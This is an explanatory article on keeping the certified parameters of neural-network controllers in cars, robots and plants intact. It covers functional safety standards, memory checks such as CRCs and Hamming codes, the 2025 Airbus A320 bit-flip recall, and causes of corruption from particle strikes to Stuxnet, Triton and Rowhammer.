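# Parameter integrity in neural network controllers for vehicles and industrial machines

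## What does it mean for a learned controller to have the certified parameters?

A learned controller is a control function, or part of one, whose behaviour follows from the trained parameters of a neural network. The parameters are stored numbers: weights, biases and scaling constants. Before the controller goes into service, the manufacturer or an outside body assesses whether it is safe enough. That assessment covers one network with one set of parameters, called the certified network. Parameter integrity means that the parameters in use are those of the certified network. A failing memory cell, a bad copy, the wrong file or an intruder can destroy this integrity, sometimes with no visible sign. The subject draws on control engineering and functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly or failing safely.

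### The control loop

In a control loop, a controller keeps a physical process on target by measuring it and correcting it over and over. Engineers call the process the plant, whether it is a distillation column, an electric motor or a car on a road. Sensors measure the plant, the controller computes a command from the measurements and a target, and actuators such as valves, motors and brakes carry the command out. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, put the loop in three equations, where t counts the steps:

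- next state of the plant: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), t)
- measurement: y(t) = h(x(t), t)
- command: u(t) = κ(r(t), y(t), t)

Here r is the target and the function κ is the controller. Because u changes x, and x changes the next y, an error in κ affects both the current output and, through the plant, the next input.

The commonest κ is still the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). It takes the error e, meaning target minus measurement, and adds up three terms:

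u = Kp·e + Ki·I + Kd·D

I is the running sum of the errors, each multiplied by the time step. D is the change in the error since the last step, divided by the time step. The gains Kp, Ki and Kd are constants that an engineer tunes for each plant, while the rest of the program can stay the same.

### Where a neural network sits in the loop

A network can replace κ and compute the commands itself. One reason to do this is speed, because a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step to find the best command over a predicted future, can be slow. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a network trained to imitate such a controller on a simulated chemical reactor. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per command on average, compared with 20.73 for the original controller. A larger example is System 0, a network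 in Figure's humanoid robot. According to the company's *Introducing Helix 02*, System 0 takes in the state of the joints and the motion of the body and outputs actuator commands a thousand times a second.

In planning, a network produces a path or a set of targets, which another layer turns into commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) explains that the classical driving system has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. The carmaker Rivian trains one network to go from raw sensor data to a trajectory, which a downstream component must still convert into steering and braking.

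A network can also supply only a measurement, leaving the rest to conventional control code. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, describe a motor drive in which a network estimates the rotor's angle from currents and voltages, replacing a physical sensor at higher speeds. They tried it on a test motor at 6,000 revolutions per minute. The conventional code gives no protection by itself, even though this arrangement looks the most cautious, because correct code will apply current at the wrong angle if the estimate is wrong.

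Industrial plants already use learned controllers. Imubit, which sells control systems to refineries, describes in *Deep Learning Process control* a neural network that runs process units in closed loop within bounds that operators set around the clock. Its *Closed-Loop Physical AI for refining and gas processing* gives the company's own count of over 100 closed-loop controllers worldwide. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, describes a similar arrangement in Japan in more detail. Engineers trained a controller by trial and error on a simulator, and it has run a butadiene purification tower for more than four years, though the article does not specify whether the trained model is a neural network. Rule-based limits constrain the controller, the plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic trips)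 stay active, and operators can switch back to conventional control.

In 2024, version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance system put perception, planning and control, from camera input to actuation, into a single trained model, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Tesla counted 1.48 million active subscriptions to the system in the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved a European version for use in the Netherlands, on the basis that the driver remains responsible and must be able to take over immediately.

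### Parameters in place of code and tuning constants

A neural network passes its inputs through layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sums. Fink and colleagues write the network as f_θ, where θ stands for all the trainable numbers. The program that does this arithmetic contains nothing about reactors or roads. The same program can keep a robot upright with one θ and make it fall with another of the same size, even though every line runs correctly in both cases.

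So θ has the role that source code has in a conventional controller. Figure reports that its System 0, with 10 million parameters, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. At 32 bits each, a common format, those parameters would fill 40 megabytes, or 320 million bits. Zhang and Li (2019) point out in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that when developers train a network before release and then stop, its weights stay fixed and it behaves deterministically. An assessor can then evaluate a definite set of weights, which is not possible if the network keeps learning in service.

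θ also does the work of tuning constants, and for the PID controller the correspondence is exact. Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, restate a classical result: a PID controller that works in time steps is a small recurrent network, meaning one with a memory. The memory holds the running sum and the last error. Three weights do the rest. With Δ for the time step, they are

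- Kp + Δ·Ki + Kd/Δ, on the present error
- Ki, on the stored sum
- −Kd/Δ, on the previous error

If the time step is 0.1 seconds and the gains Kp, Ki and Kd are 2, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights are 3.05, 0.5 and −1. Reversing the sign of the last weight, which takes one flipped bit in the usual number formats, changes the gains to 4, 0.5 and −0.1. The proportional gain doubles, and the derivative term, which is meant to damp the motion, acts in the opposite direction.

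An engineer who saw a derivative gain of −0.1 on a screen would probably question it. Nobody can check ten million weights this way, because a single weight in a large network rarely has a meaning that can be compared with the plant.

### The vocabulary of functional safety

A safety function is something a system does to keep risk acceptable, such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers analyse the hazards and then grade how reliable each safety function has to be. The general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. Its counterpart for road vehicles, ISO 26262, has ASIL A to D, with D the strictest. Both standards were written for conventional hardware and software.

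Scholz and colleagues explain that a higher ASIL grade brings numerical limits on hardware failure rates and a minimum share of faults that automatic checks must cover. For software, ISO 26262 sets no target failure rate and instead prescribes development and testing methods.

Parameters can be wrong because of a random hardware fault or a systematic fault. A random hardware fault, such as a failed memory cell, happens at an unpredictable time, but engineers can measure its rate across many cells. A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design, training, manufacture or maintenance. It is present in every copy and appears whenever the conditions that expose it arise, so a failure rate means little. A bit flipped by a stray particle in one car is a random fault, and a second computer in that car with its own copy of the parameters would produce a different output. But if a release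 engineer packs last month's file into an update, the fault is systematic and both computers will produce the same wrong output.

A safe state is an operating state without unreasonable risk. A press can reach one by stopping, and a driver assistance system can reach one by handing control to an attentive driver, which takes a moment. A safe state is harder to reach for a humanoid balancing on two legs, because cutting the power makes it fall.

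The fault-tolerant time interval is the time from a fault to the hazard it would cause if nothing reacted. The system must detect the fault and reach the safe state within that interval. Nebot and Berrio Perez give a rate of 36 cycles a second for Tesla's system, so one cycle lasts just under 28 milliseconds. A car at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 0.9 metres in that time. If a wrong steering command became dangerous after 200 milliseconds (a figure chosen only for illustration), the system would have about seven cycles to find the fault and respond. The butadiene tower operates more slowly. Before the learned controller took over, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. A slower check might be enough for such a plant, although the true interval depends on the hazard and not on how often people adjust valves.

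### Two meanings of "integrity"

The word "integrity" has two easily confused meanings in this field. In computing, data has integrity when nobody and nothing has altered it without authorisation, and this is the sense used in "parameter integrity". In functional safety, as in the term "safety integrity level", integrity means how likely a safety function is to work when needed.

A controller's parameters can be intact without making it safe, and a safety function can be dependable even if the network's parameters have changed. A badly trained network will steer badly even if its parameters stay unchanged for ten years. A separate pressure trip that doesn't use those parameters remains fully dependable when they change. A sentence such as "the controller has high integrity" could therefore mean that its file is intact or that it is fit to protect people.

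### Two claims in one safety case

A safety case is the argument, with its evidence, that a system meets its safety requirements. Zhang and Li report that ISO 26262 makes one mandatory. For a learned controller the argument rests on two claims:

- The safety claim: the certified network is acceptably safe in its intended use.
- The identity claim: the network now running is the certified network.

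Most of what people call safety evidence supports the safety claim. For the Tesla approval, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists more than 1,000 test runs, over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, objected in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system appears to go beyond what forthcoming United Nations rules foresee. That dispute is about the safety claim, and settling it would not establish which parameters a given car is running at a given time.

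The safety claim is hard to establish even when the parameters have not changed. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) reports that networks that had passed validation on recorded data did worse once they acted in a physical loop, because their own actions altered the system they had modelled. Good evidence for the claim must therefore come at least partly from closed-loop operation.

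Both claims are needed to show that the running controller is acceptably safe, which is what matters to people near the machine. Let S(θ) mean "a controller with parameters θ is acceptably safe in this use", and let θ* be the certified parameters and θ′ the ones now running. The safety claim is S(θ*) and the identity claim is θ′ = θ*. Together they imply S(θ′).

Without the claim that θ′ and θ* are identical, the test reports, proofs and kilometres behind S(θ*) give no ground for believing either that θ′ is safe or that it is lethal. That evidence would be the same whether θ′ differed from θ* by a harmless rounding or was all zeros, in which case the car would never steer. The reactor study, for example, reports a certified bound on how far the trained network's commands can stray from those of the original controller, and no constraint violations over 16,000 simulated steps. If the weights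 are then altered, the bound still holds for the network that was certified, but that network is no longer the one running.

The identity claim alone does not establish that the controller is safe either, because θ′ = θ* can hold for a network that failed its tests or that nobody tested.

Evidence about θ* sometimes still applies after a small change to the parameters, but relying on it requires showing separately that S(θ) holds for every θ within some stated distance of θ*. The PID example, where one flipped bit doubled a gain, is a reason not to assume this.

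A shared product name does not show that two controllers are the same. RDW warns that the American and European versions of Tesla's software are not comparable one-to-one, so kilometres driven with the American version are weak evidence about the European one. Both versions were called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) until Tesla changed the name to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, attributes the change to German objections that the old name was misleading.

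Experience in service can in principle cover both claims at once, since cars on the road run whatever parameters they actually hold. The chance of dangerous behaviour is at most the chance of it with the certified parameters plus the chance that the parameters differ, but fleet data limits this sum only coarsely. RDW reports that nearly 40,000 cars have driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since approval without a relevant incident. At an assumed average of 50 kilometres an hour, that is 480,000 hours. If parameters went dangerously wrong once in 100 million hours, the expected number of cases in that time would be about 0.005. Even at a hundred times that rate, there would more likely than not have been no cases, and if one had occurred, an attentive driver might have caught it.

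The identity claim therefore needs its own evidence. This evidence is easier to get in one respect, because an assessor can compare two sets of numbers without understanding what they do. But an assessor can establish the safety claim once for each version and use, whereas the identity claim has to hold in each machine separately and can become false while the machine is running.

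## How do conventional controllers protect their stored program and data?

Conventional controllers share this weakness because their programs and tuning constants are also stored bits that can change after the assessment. Engineers have dealt with it for decades, mostly by checking the memory for changes, but also by restricting who or what can alter it.

### Checking memory that should stay the same

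In IEC 61508, "invariable memory" means memory whose contents should stay fixed in service, such as the chip that holds a controller's program and constants. Part 7 of the standard describes five ways to detect changes in it. Anyone can read the wording of 2000 in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2009), which gives these detection figures:

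| Measure | Extra data | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Modified checksum | one word per block | every odd number of wrong bits, about 50% of possible bit failures |
| One-word signature | 8-bit CRC per block | all one-bit failures, all failures within one word, about 99.6% of possible bit failures |
| Double-word signature | 16-bit CRC per block | all one-bit failures, all failures within one word, about 99.998% of possible bit failures |
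| Modified Hamming code | several bits per word | in a 16-bit word, all one-bit and two-bit failures and some larger ones |
| Block replication | a second copy of the block | all bit failures |

The figures are guidance from an informative annex. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) is a technical revision that replaced the 2000 text, so a manufacturer working to this second edition should base any coverage claim on it. The CRC percentages follow from arithmetic and do not depend on the edition.

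A checksum condenses a block of memory into one word by a fixed rule. The software stores this word, repeats the calculation later and reports a failure if the two results differ. A simple rule is exclusive-or, which records whether the number of ones in each bit position is odd or even across the block. It detects any error with an odd number of flipped bits, which covers half of all possible error patterns, but two flips in the same position of different words cancel out.

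A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the whole block as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed pattern called the generator, and keeps the remainder as the block's signature. The procedure is ordinary long division with exclusive-or in place of subtraction. With the generator 1011, the data 1101 (followed by three zeros to make room for the remainder) leave a remainder of 001. If the second bit flips, the data become 1001 and the remainder becomes 110, which does not match the signature, so the test fails.

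An n-bit signature has 2^n possible values. If an error turns the block into some other pattern at random, the chance that this pattern leaves the old remainder is about 1 in 2^n. The check therefore detects a share of 1 − 2^−n:

- 8 bits: 1 − 1/256 = 99.6%
- 16 bits: 1 − 1/65,536 = 99.998%

An exact count gives almost the same result. An error goes undetected only if the pattern of flipped bits is divisible by the generator. A block of k bits has 2^k − 1 possible error patterns, and 2^(k−n) − 1 of them are divisible. In the four-bit example that is 1 in 15. The one pattern is 1011, which turns 1101 into 0110 and leaves the remainder 001 again. As the block gets longer, the share of undetected patterns approaches 1 in 2^n.

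These percentages assume that all error patterns are equally likely, which is not true of real memory. A stray particle usually flips one bit or a few neighbouring ones, while a random pattern would flip about half the bits in the block. The table also mixes two measures: the checksum's 50% includes only the errors it is certain to catch, while the CRC figures are averages over all patterns. Averaged the same way, an 8-bit exclusive-or checksum would also reach 99.6%. The CRC is better at catching the errors that are likely to happen. In a long block, the 8-bit checksum misses about one in eight random pairs of flips, and a well-chosen 8-bit CRC misses about one in 255. An n-bit CRC also catches every error whose flipped bits all lie within n consecutive bits.

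An n-bit CRC with a suitable generator detects any two flipped bits in a block of up to 2^n − 1 bits, including the signature. For a 16-bit CRC, that limit is about 8 kilobytes. Checking the 40 megabytes of parameters in Figure's System 0 as one block would require a signature of at least 29 bits, or 32 in practice. A CRC does not stop an intruder, because anyone who can rewrite the block can also calculate a matching signature.

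### Codes for single words and second copies

A CRC over a block finds an error only when the software next reads the whole block. A Hamming code protects each word, and the hardware can check it at every read. For a 16-bit data word, the stored bits are numbered from 1, and positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hold check bits. Each check bit keeps the number of ones even across the positions whose sum of powers of two includes the check bit's own position number. Position 13 is 8 + 4 + 1, so if that bit flips, checks 8, 4 and 1 fail, and their sum gives the position of the error. The hardware can then flip the bit back. One more check bit, which covers the whole word, distinguishes a single flip from a double one. In total, a 16-bit word needs 6 extra bits and a 64-bit word needs 8.

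Error-correcting memory commonly uses a code in which any two valid words differ in at least four bits. After one bit flips, the stored word is still closest to the correct one, so the memory can correct it. After two flips, it may be halfway between two valid words, so the memory can report the error but not correct it. Three flips can leave the stored word one bit away from a wrong valid word. The memory then changes it to that word, and the controller uses a false value.

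A fault in the address circuits can also cause the memory to return an intact word from the wrong address. The same code can detect this if the check bits depend on the address as well as the data.

Block replication is the simplest measure and uses the most memory. The controller keeps a copy of the same content in each of two memories, reads them in parallel and reports any difference. One copy is stored with every bit inverted, because a fault that forces the same line to 1 in both memories would otherwise produce two identical wrong values. With only two copies, the controller cannot determine which one is right. It also cannot detect a wrong file loaded into both memories, since the copies agree.

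### Copies in working memory

Many controllers copy constants into working memory (RAM) at start-up because it is faster, so the copy in use can be wrong even when the original is intact. Part 7 has separate tests for RAM. In the "march" test, the processor fills a range of cells with a uniform pattern, checks and inverts each cell in turn, and then repeats this in reverse order. The test finds cells that no longer hold a value reliably, but it overwrites their contents. A variant called "transparent galpat" preserves the contents and uses signatures to check whether inverting one cell disturbs the others. But if a particle has already changed a constant in a healthy cell, this test takes the wrong value as its starting point and passes.

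Software can protect the values themselves by keeping several copies. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes this method in the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380. The main protection was redundant equipment, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also required protection in the software. The developers identified the critical data and stored three copies of each item, one of them inverted. When a copy differed from the other two, the software restored it and added one to a permanent count of corruptions. The aviation guidance that Daniels summarises also includes periodic checksums over critical memory, constants in read-only memory, and little use of unprotected cache, the small fast memory inside a processor.

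Storing three copies of a few hundred critical values adds little overhead, but developers must know which values are critical. The A380 developers needed a hazard analysis to identify them.

### Calibration data in road vehicles

The closest conventional counterpart to a neural network's parameters is calibration data. In ISO 26262, this means values that engineers apply after building the software, such as an engine's idle speed or a table that relates pedal position to torque. These values let one program behave differently in different vehicle models. Part 6 of the standard, which covers software, prohibits executable code in calibration data and requires developers to specify the valid values, their units and purpose, and how they depend on one another.

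Part 6 also covers unintended changes to safety-related calibration data, and lists plausibility checks, redundant storage and error-detecting codes as ways to detect them. Redundant storage and error-detecting codes work as in IEC 61508. A plausibility check compares a value with what makes sense for the vehicle. In the PID controller whose derivative gain changed from 0.1 to −0.1, a rule that gains must not be negative would have caught the flipped bit. A CRC would also catch a change from 0.1 to 0.2, which this rule would miss. But if an engineer types −0.1 by mistake before the software calculates the CRC, every later CRC check will pass, and only the plausibility rule can catch the error.

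Plausibility checks therefore provide a little evidence for the safety claim as well as the identity claim, because a calibration value has a physical meaning and a known sensible range.

### Parameter data items in aviation

DO-178C, the guideline that aviation authorities accept for airborne software, goes further by treating data as a separate product. A parameter data item is a set of data, such as a database or configuration table, that influences how software behaves without changing the executable code. The developer manages it as a separate configuration item. The developer may verify the program once and each data file separately, so a new table does not require repeating all the program's tests.

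The developer may verify the data file separately from the program only if tests show that the program correctly handles every file with the specified structure and attributes, and that it copes with files that break the specification. All the program's behaviour that results from the data must also be verifiable. If these conditions do not hold, the developer has to verify the program and data together. In either case, the file has to be correct and complete.

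This is manageable for a table of maximum flap speeds, because a reviewer can compare each entry with the engineering document it came from, and a test can show that the program looks up the right row. The weights of a neural network also fit the definition of a parameter data item, but verifying "all the behaviour that results from the data" would mean verifying nearly everything the controller does.

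### Keeping other software and wrong versions out

Memory checks find a change after it happens, but engineers can prevent some changes, particularly those caused by other software on the same computer. ISO 26262 uses the term "freedom from interference" for the absence of failures that spread from one element to another and violate a safety requirement. Suppose a car's display and brakes share a processor, and a bug makes the display program write past the end of its table into the brake constants. The manufacturer can either develop the display program to the same strict grade as the brakes, which is expensive, or show that the program cannot interfere with the brakes.

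Conventional controllers usually use a memory protection unit, a circuit that checks the address of every write and blocks writes outside the regions open to the running program. The unit cannot stop a program from writing a wrong value where it has permission to write. Hardware that moves data without going through the processor may need its own protection unit. Freedom from interference also covers timing and communication, because a display program that takes up all the processor's time can disable the brakes without writing to the braking program's memory.

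Configuration management deals with human mistakes. The manufacturer gives every version of every item an identifier, records which versions make up an approved product, controls changes to them, and tracks what each machine carries. This process establishes the correct contents, and a technician needs it to know which CRC value to expect, but it does not detect a flipped bit. It also lets the manufacturer find and correct a faulty version quickly, as Airbus had to do in November 2025.

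### The Airbus A320 case

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down without a command while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. According to preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), the aircraft lost about 100 feet, 22 people had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Ladkin (2025) repeated a figure of 14,500 feet in five minutes but warned about its source. This figure does not fit the NTSB's account of the upset and may describe the later descent.

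The movement lasted four to five seconds, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators. It probably occurred during a switchover between the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll. JetBlue identified ELAC 2 as the cause in a fault report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, and mechanics replaced the computer.

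On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* explains that the alert concerned only ELAC B hardware running software standard L104. The same hardware with earlier software was not affected. Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight.

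EASA ordered operators to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. In the worst case, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure. The fix was to reinstall the previous software, L103+. The Belgian space-weather centre STCE reports in *Single Event Upset* that the action covered about 6,000 aircraft, of which fewer than 100 still needed the fix by 1 December. About two-thirds of the aircraft needed only a brief grounding to reload software, according to industry sources in CTV News' *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident*. The FAA estimated three hours of work per aircraft.

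That speed depended on exact version records. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, identifies each unit by part number. The loadable version is 3945129118 with L104 and 3945129117 with L103+. An operator who knew only that an aircraft had "an ELAC B" could not have told whether it was safe to fly.

A software update can change what happens after a particle hits a chip, though not how often this occurs. Daniels explains that airliners rely mainly on redundancy, in which several channels calculate the same result and a vote discards any result that differs. Error-correcting memory helps but does not cover the processor's registers and cache. Daniels offers a guess that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked protection such as triple copies. Ladkin relays that Thales, which makes the ELAC,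 told Reuters it was not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

If Daniels is right, the update contained a systematic fault, despite being approved, that left the aircraft exposed to a random one. A checksum over the stored program could have passed throughout the flight, because the aircraft was running the approved version of L104 and the bit flip may have occurred in working data.

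### Was it the Sun?

Space-weather researchers soon questioned the reference to solar radiation. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer called it "somewhat puzzling", because radiation at that altitude was normal on 30 October. The largest radiation event of its kind in 20 years came on 11 November, when levels at cruising altitude briefly reached almost ten times normal. STCE thinks the most plausible trigger is a cosmic ray, a particle from outside the solar system.

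Aviation's Week in Charts, an analytics newsletter, adds that no aircraft is known to have pitched down during the November storm. This is weak evidence against a particle strike, because an hour at ten times the normal rate exposes an aircraft to about as many particles as ten ordinary hours, and the fleet had already flown with L104 for far longer than that.

The risk depends on the source of the particle. If the fault required a solar storm, airlines could reduce the risk by watching forecasts and delaying flights. But cosmic rays arrive all the time, so if an ordinary one was enough, the same fault could have happened on any flight with L104.

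It is less certain that a particle was involved at all. STCE reports that Airbus tested various scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a bit flip caused by radiation. That conclusion is only as reliable as the list of scenarios. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, and that they allege the airline knew of a recurring autopilot glitch involving the ELACs. If that is true, a single chance strike is a less convincing explanation.

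In 2008 an Airbus A330, Qantas flight 72, pitched down violently, injuring more than 100 people. According to STCE, Australian investigators blamed a faulty sensor unit and a design limitation in the flight-control software, which could treat repeated spikes in the sensor data as a real measurement. They judged a particle strike extremely unlikely to be the cause. A memory check on the flight-control program would have found nothing wrong, because the program was intact and the false data came from outside it.

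In its preliminary text, the NTSB describes a concern with the ELAC software's design as a possible contributing factor. Daniels noted in May 2026 that the investigation was still open. EASA attributes the problem to a susceptibility that a software update introduced. EASA's July directive still lists the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The directive keeps the ban on L104 but allows later versions that Airbus approves.

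## How can a controller's parameters change without anyone intending it?

A controller's parameters can change when a bit flips, a technician installs the wrong file, or an intruder alters the correct one. The people responsible for the controller intend none of these changes. Some last for one calculation and others for years, and a check that catches one kind often misses another.

An engineer finds a change by comparing the parameters with a reference, which is the manufacturer's copy or signature of the certified parameters. There are usually at least two copies of the parameters to check, one in a file in permanent storage and one in working memory that the controller uses as it runs. The comparison reveals a change only if the engineer checks the copy that changed and the reference is correct.

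| Cause | Type | How long it lasts | Comparison that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle strike | random | until something rewrites the cell | running copy with reference |
| Low voltage | random if a part fails, systematic if the design is at fault | one bad read, or until a reload | running copy with reference, if stored bits changed |
| Ageing memory cell | mostly random | until someone rewrites or replaces the memory | copy in that memory with reference |
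| Fault between storage and processor | random or systematic | one read, or until the next restart | running copy with reference, if the fault altered that copy |
| Wrong version or partial update | systematic | until someone reinstalls the software | complete set of files with the release record |
| Wrong preprocessing constants or sensors | systematic | until someone corrects the configuration | constants and hardware with the approved configuration |
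| Tampering | malicious | until a reload or reinstallation | altered copy with a reference the intruder cannot change |
| Corruption before certification | random, systematic or malicious | as long as the version is in use | none |

### Accidents in the hardware

A particle strike, the suspected trigger in the A320 case, deposits charge in a chip and can flip a bit without damaging the memory cell. Engineers call this a soft error, and rewriting the correct value repairs it.

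Low voltage can corrupt many memory cells at once. In static memory, the kind inside processors, each cell holds its bit with a small circuit that needs a minimum voltage. If the voltage sags below that, for example when a large motor starts, the weakest cells can lose their bits. The cause of the sag may be random, such as a failed capacitor in one unit, or systematic, such as a power supply that is too small for the machine. Two redundant computers on the same supply may both have wrong parameters afterward, though probably in different places.

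Ageing affects permanent storage and working memory in different ways. Flash memory, where many controllers keep their parameter file, stores bits as charge behind an insulator. This charge leaks away over the years, faster in heat. Dynamic memory (DRAM), the usual working memory of larger computers, loses its charge within a fraction of a second unless a circuit refreshes it. An ageing DRAM cell may begin to lose its bit between refreshes, perhaps only when it is hot, so a test in a cool workshop can miss the fault.

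Some chips also calculate wrongly occasionally. *Low Overhead SW-based HW Fault Tolerance for tinyML and Security Applications* (Mueller-Gritschneder, Kappes and Geier) cites studies by Meta and Google that found more silent data corruption than expected in data-centre processors. Silent data corruption is a wrong result with no error report, such as a sum of 64 that becomes 65,600 because one bit flipped. The defects that caused it had either escaped factory tests or developed later. The same problem may reach cars as their AI chips move to more advanced manufacturing processes.

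A parameter typically travels from flash to working memory, then to the processor's cache, and then to a register for multiplication. A bad connection or address circuit can deliver a wrong value at any step. If this happens while the controller copies the parameters into working memory at start-up, the error lasts until the next restart, and a check of the flash will pass. If it happens while the processor fetches a parameter from a correct working copy, the error may affect only one command, and a check of working memory will pass too. Catching this second kind of error requires another method, such as doing the calculation twice.

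A flipped bit alone does not show whether someone caused it. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) lists radiation as a cause alongside deliberate methods such as voltage and clock disturbances, lasers and electromagnetic interference. It adds that flips can occur singly, in clusters within one word or in bursts across neighbouring cells. Clusters can defeat ordinary error-correcting memory.

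### How a brief upset becomes a lasting fault

A particle strike is over almost instantly, but its effect lasts as long as the wrong value stays in memory. A corrupted measurement usually lasts one cycle, because the next sensor reading overwrites it. In Tesla's system, which runs 36 cycles a second, a corrupted camera pixel lasts 1/36 of a second.

The controller writes a weight into working memory once, at start-up, and then only reads it. If a bit in the weight flips one minute into an hour's drive, the network will use the wrong value in about 127,000 further cycles. A network that issues a thousand commands a second, like Figure's System 0, would use it 3.5 million times. Refreshing the memory does not correct the error, because it writes back whatever bit the cell holds.

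A PID controller stores both a running sum of errors and a set of fixed gains. If a bit flips in the sum, the plant moves off target, and the new errors gradually bring the sum back, provided the loop is stable and nothing breaks in the meantime. If a bit flips in a gain, nothing in the loop restores it, and the controller keeps using the wrong value to respond to errors. Likewise, nothing in the loop restores a neural network's weights if they are corrupted.

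Flips in working memory also accumulate until the next reload. A car that reloads its parameters at every start clears these flips often, while a refinery controller may run for months without a reload. At the same error rate, a controller that restarts every 90 days accumulates 90 times as many flips between reloads as one that restarts daily.

### Mistakes in installation and configuration

A technician may install the wrong version of a parameter file even though every bit of that file is correct. If the file carries its own CRC, the check still passes, because the CRC was computed from that version. To detect the mistake, the controller has to compare the file with a value from the release record for that particular machine.

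A partial update leaves the controller with a mix of old and new parameter blocks. Suppose a small steering network has two units in its first layer, and in the old version the first responds to the car's distance from the lane centre and the second to its speed. Training usually starts from random values, so in the new version the two units may have swapped places, with the second layer arranged to match. Both versions steer correctly. But if an interrupted update combines the old first layer with the new second layer, the network multiplies speed by the weight for distance. Each block still passes its own CRC, so only a signature check over the complete set will detect the mix.

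Preprocessing constants cause a less obvious mismatch. Networks usually receive scaled measurements, such as a temperature minus its average in the training data, divided by its spread. Suppose a network was trained with an average of 50 °C and a spread of 10 °C, but the machine uses 40 °C and 20 °C from another version. A reading of 70 °C then becomes 1.5, the value that represented 65 °C in training, and a reading of 50 °C is treated as 55 °C. At 60 °C the two errors cancel, so a technician who tests the machine at that temperature will find nothing wrong. Developers may keep these constants in a separate file or in the program, where a check of the weight file will miss them.

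Sensors can be mismatched too. A workshop may fit a camera with a different lens or swap the connections of two pressure sensors. The stored numbers are still correct, and the identity claim is still true. But the safety claim no longer applies, because it covers the certified network only in its intended use, which includes the sensors. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the part numbers and wiring with the approved configuration, or notice that the readings make no sense.

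Even a correct release process can alter the numbers, since preparing a network for a particular chip often involves rounding or rearranging its parameters.

### Attacks on conventional controllers

Intruders changed the programs of industrial controllers long before anyone attacked a neural network in one. *SoK* (2024), a review of controller security, describes Stuxnet as the first documented malware for such controllers. Stuxnet reached the controllers through a computer that engineers used to program them, installed its own control programs on two Siemens models, and damaged centrifuges while the system reported normal operation. A controller's own report is therefore weak evidence of its integrity if an intruder may have changed the software that produces it.

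Triton, also called HatMan, is malware that attacked safety controllers. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that attackers used it in June and August 2017 against a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. They moved through the company's office and plant networks to reach the Triconex controllers, which were there to start a safe shutdown in an emergency. The US government attributes the malware to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

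ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's response team for industrial control systems, describes malware that changed a controller's firmware in working memory. The permanent copy was in a read-only chip, so comparing it with the manufacturer's original during the attack would have shown no difference. The changes appeared to exist only in working memory, so a restart should have removed them.

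A physical key on the controller offered some protection, because the controller accepted new programs only when the key was in the "PROGRAM" position. But once the malware was installed, attackers could use it with the key in any position.

The attack was discovered because the malware had bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly, the plant automatically went into a safe state, and people investigating the shutdown found the intrusion. The plant responded correctly to the anomaly, but better-written malware might not have caused one. ICS-CERT saw no reason to assume that the attackers had left the bugs unfixed.

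ICS-CERT also notes that a damaged safety controller does not disturb a process that is working normally, because the safety controller does not run the process. A learned controller often does, so altered parameters could disturb the plant directly.

### Tampering with network parameters in memory

Researchers have shown that an ordinary program can change a network's parameters without permission to write to them. The program exploits an electrical effect called Rowhammer, in which accessing one row of DRAM cells very frequently makes neighbouring rows lose charge and flips some of their bits. A memory protection unit does not stop this, because the program never attempts a forbidden write.

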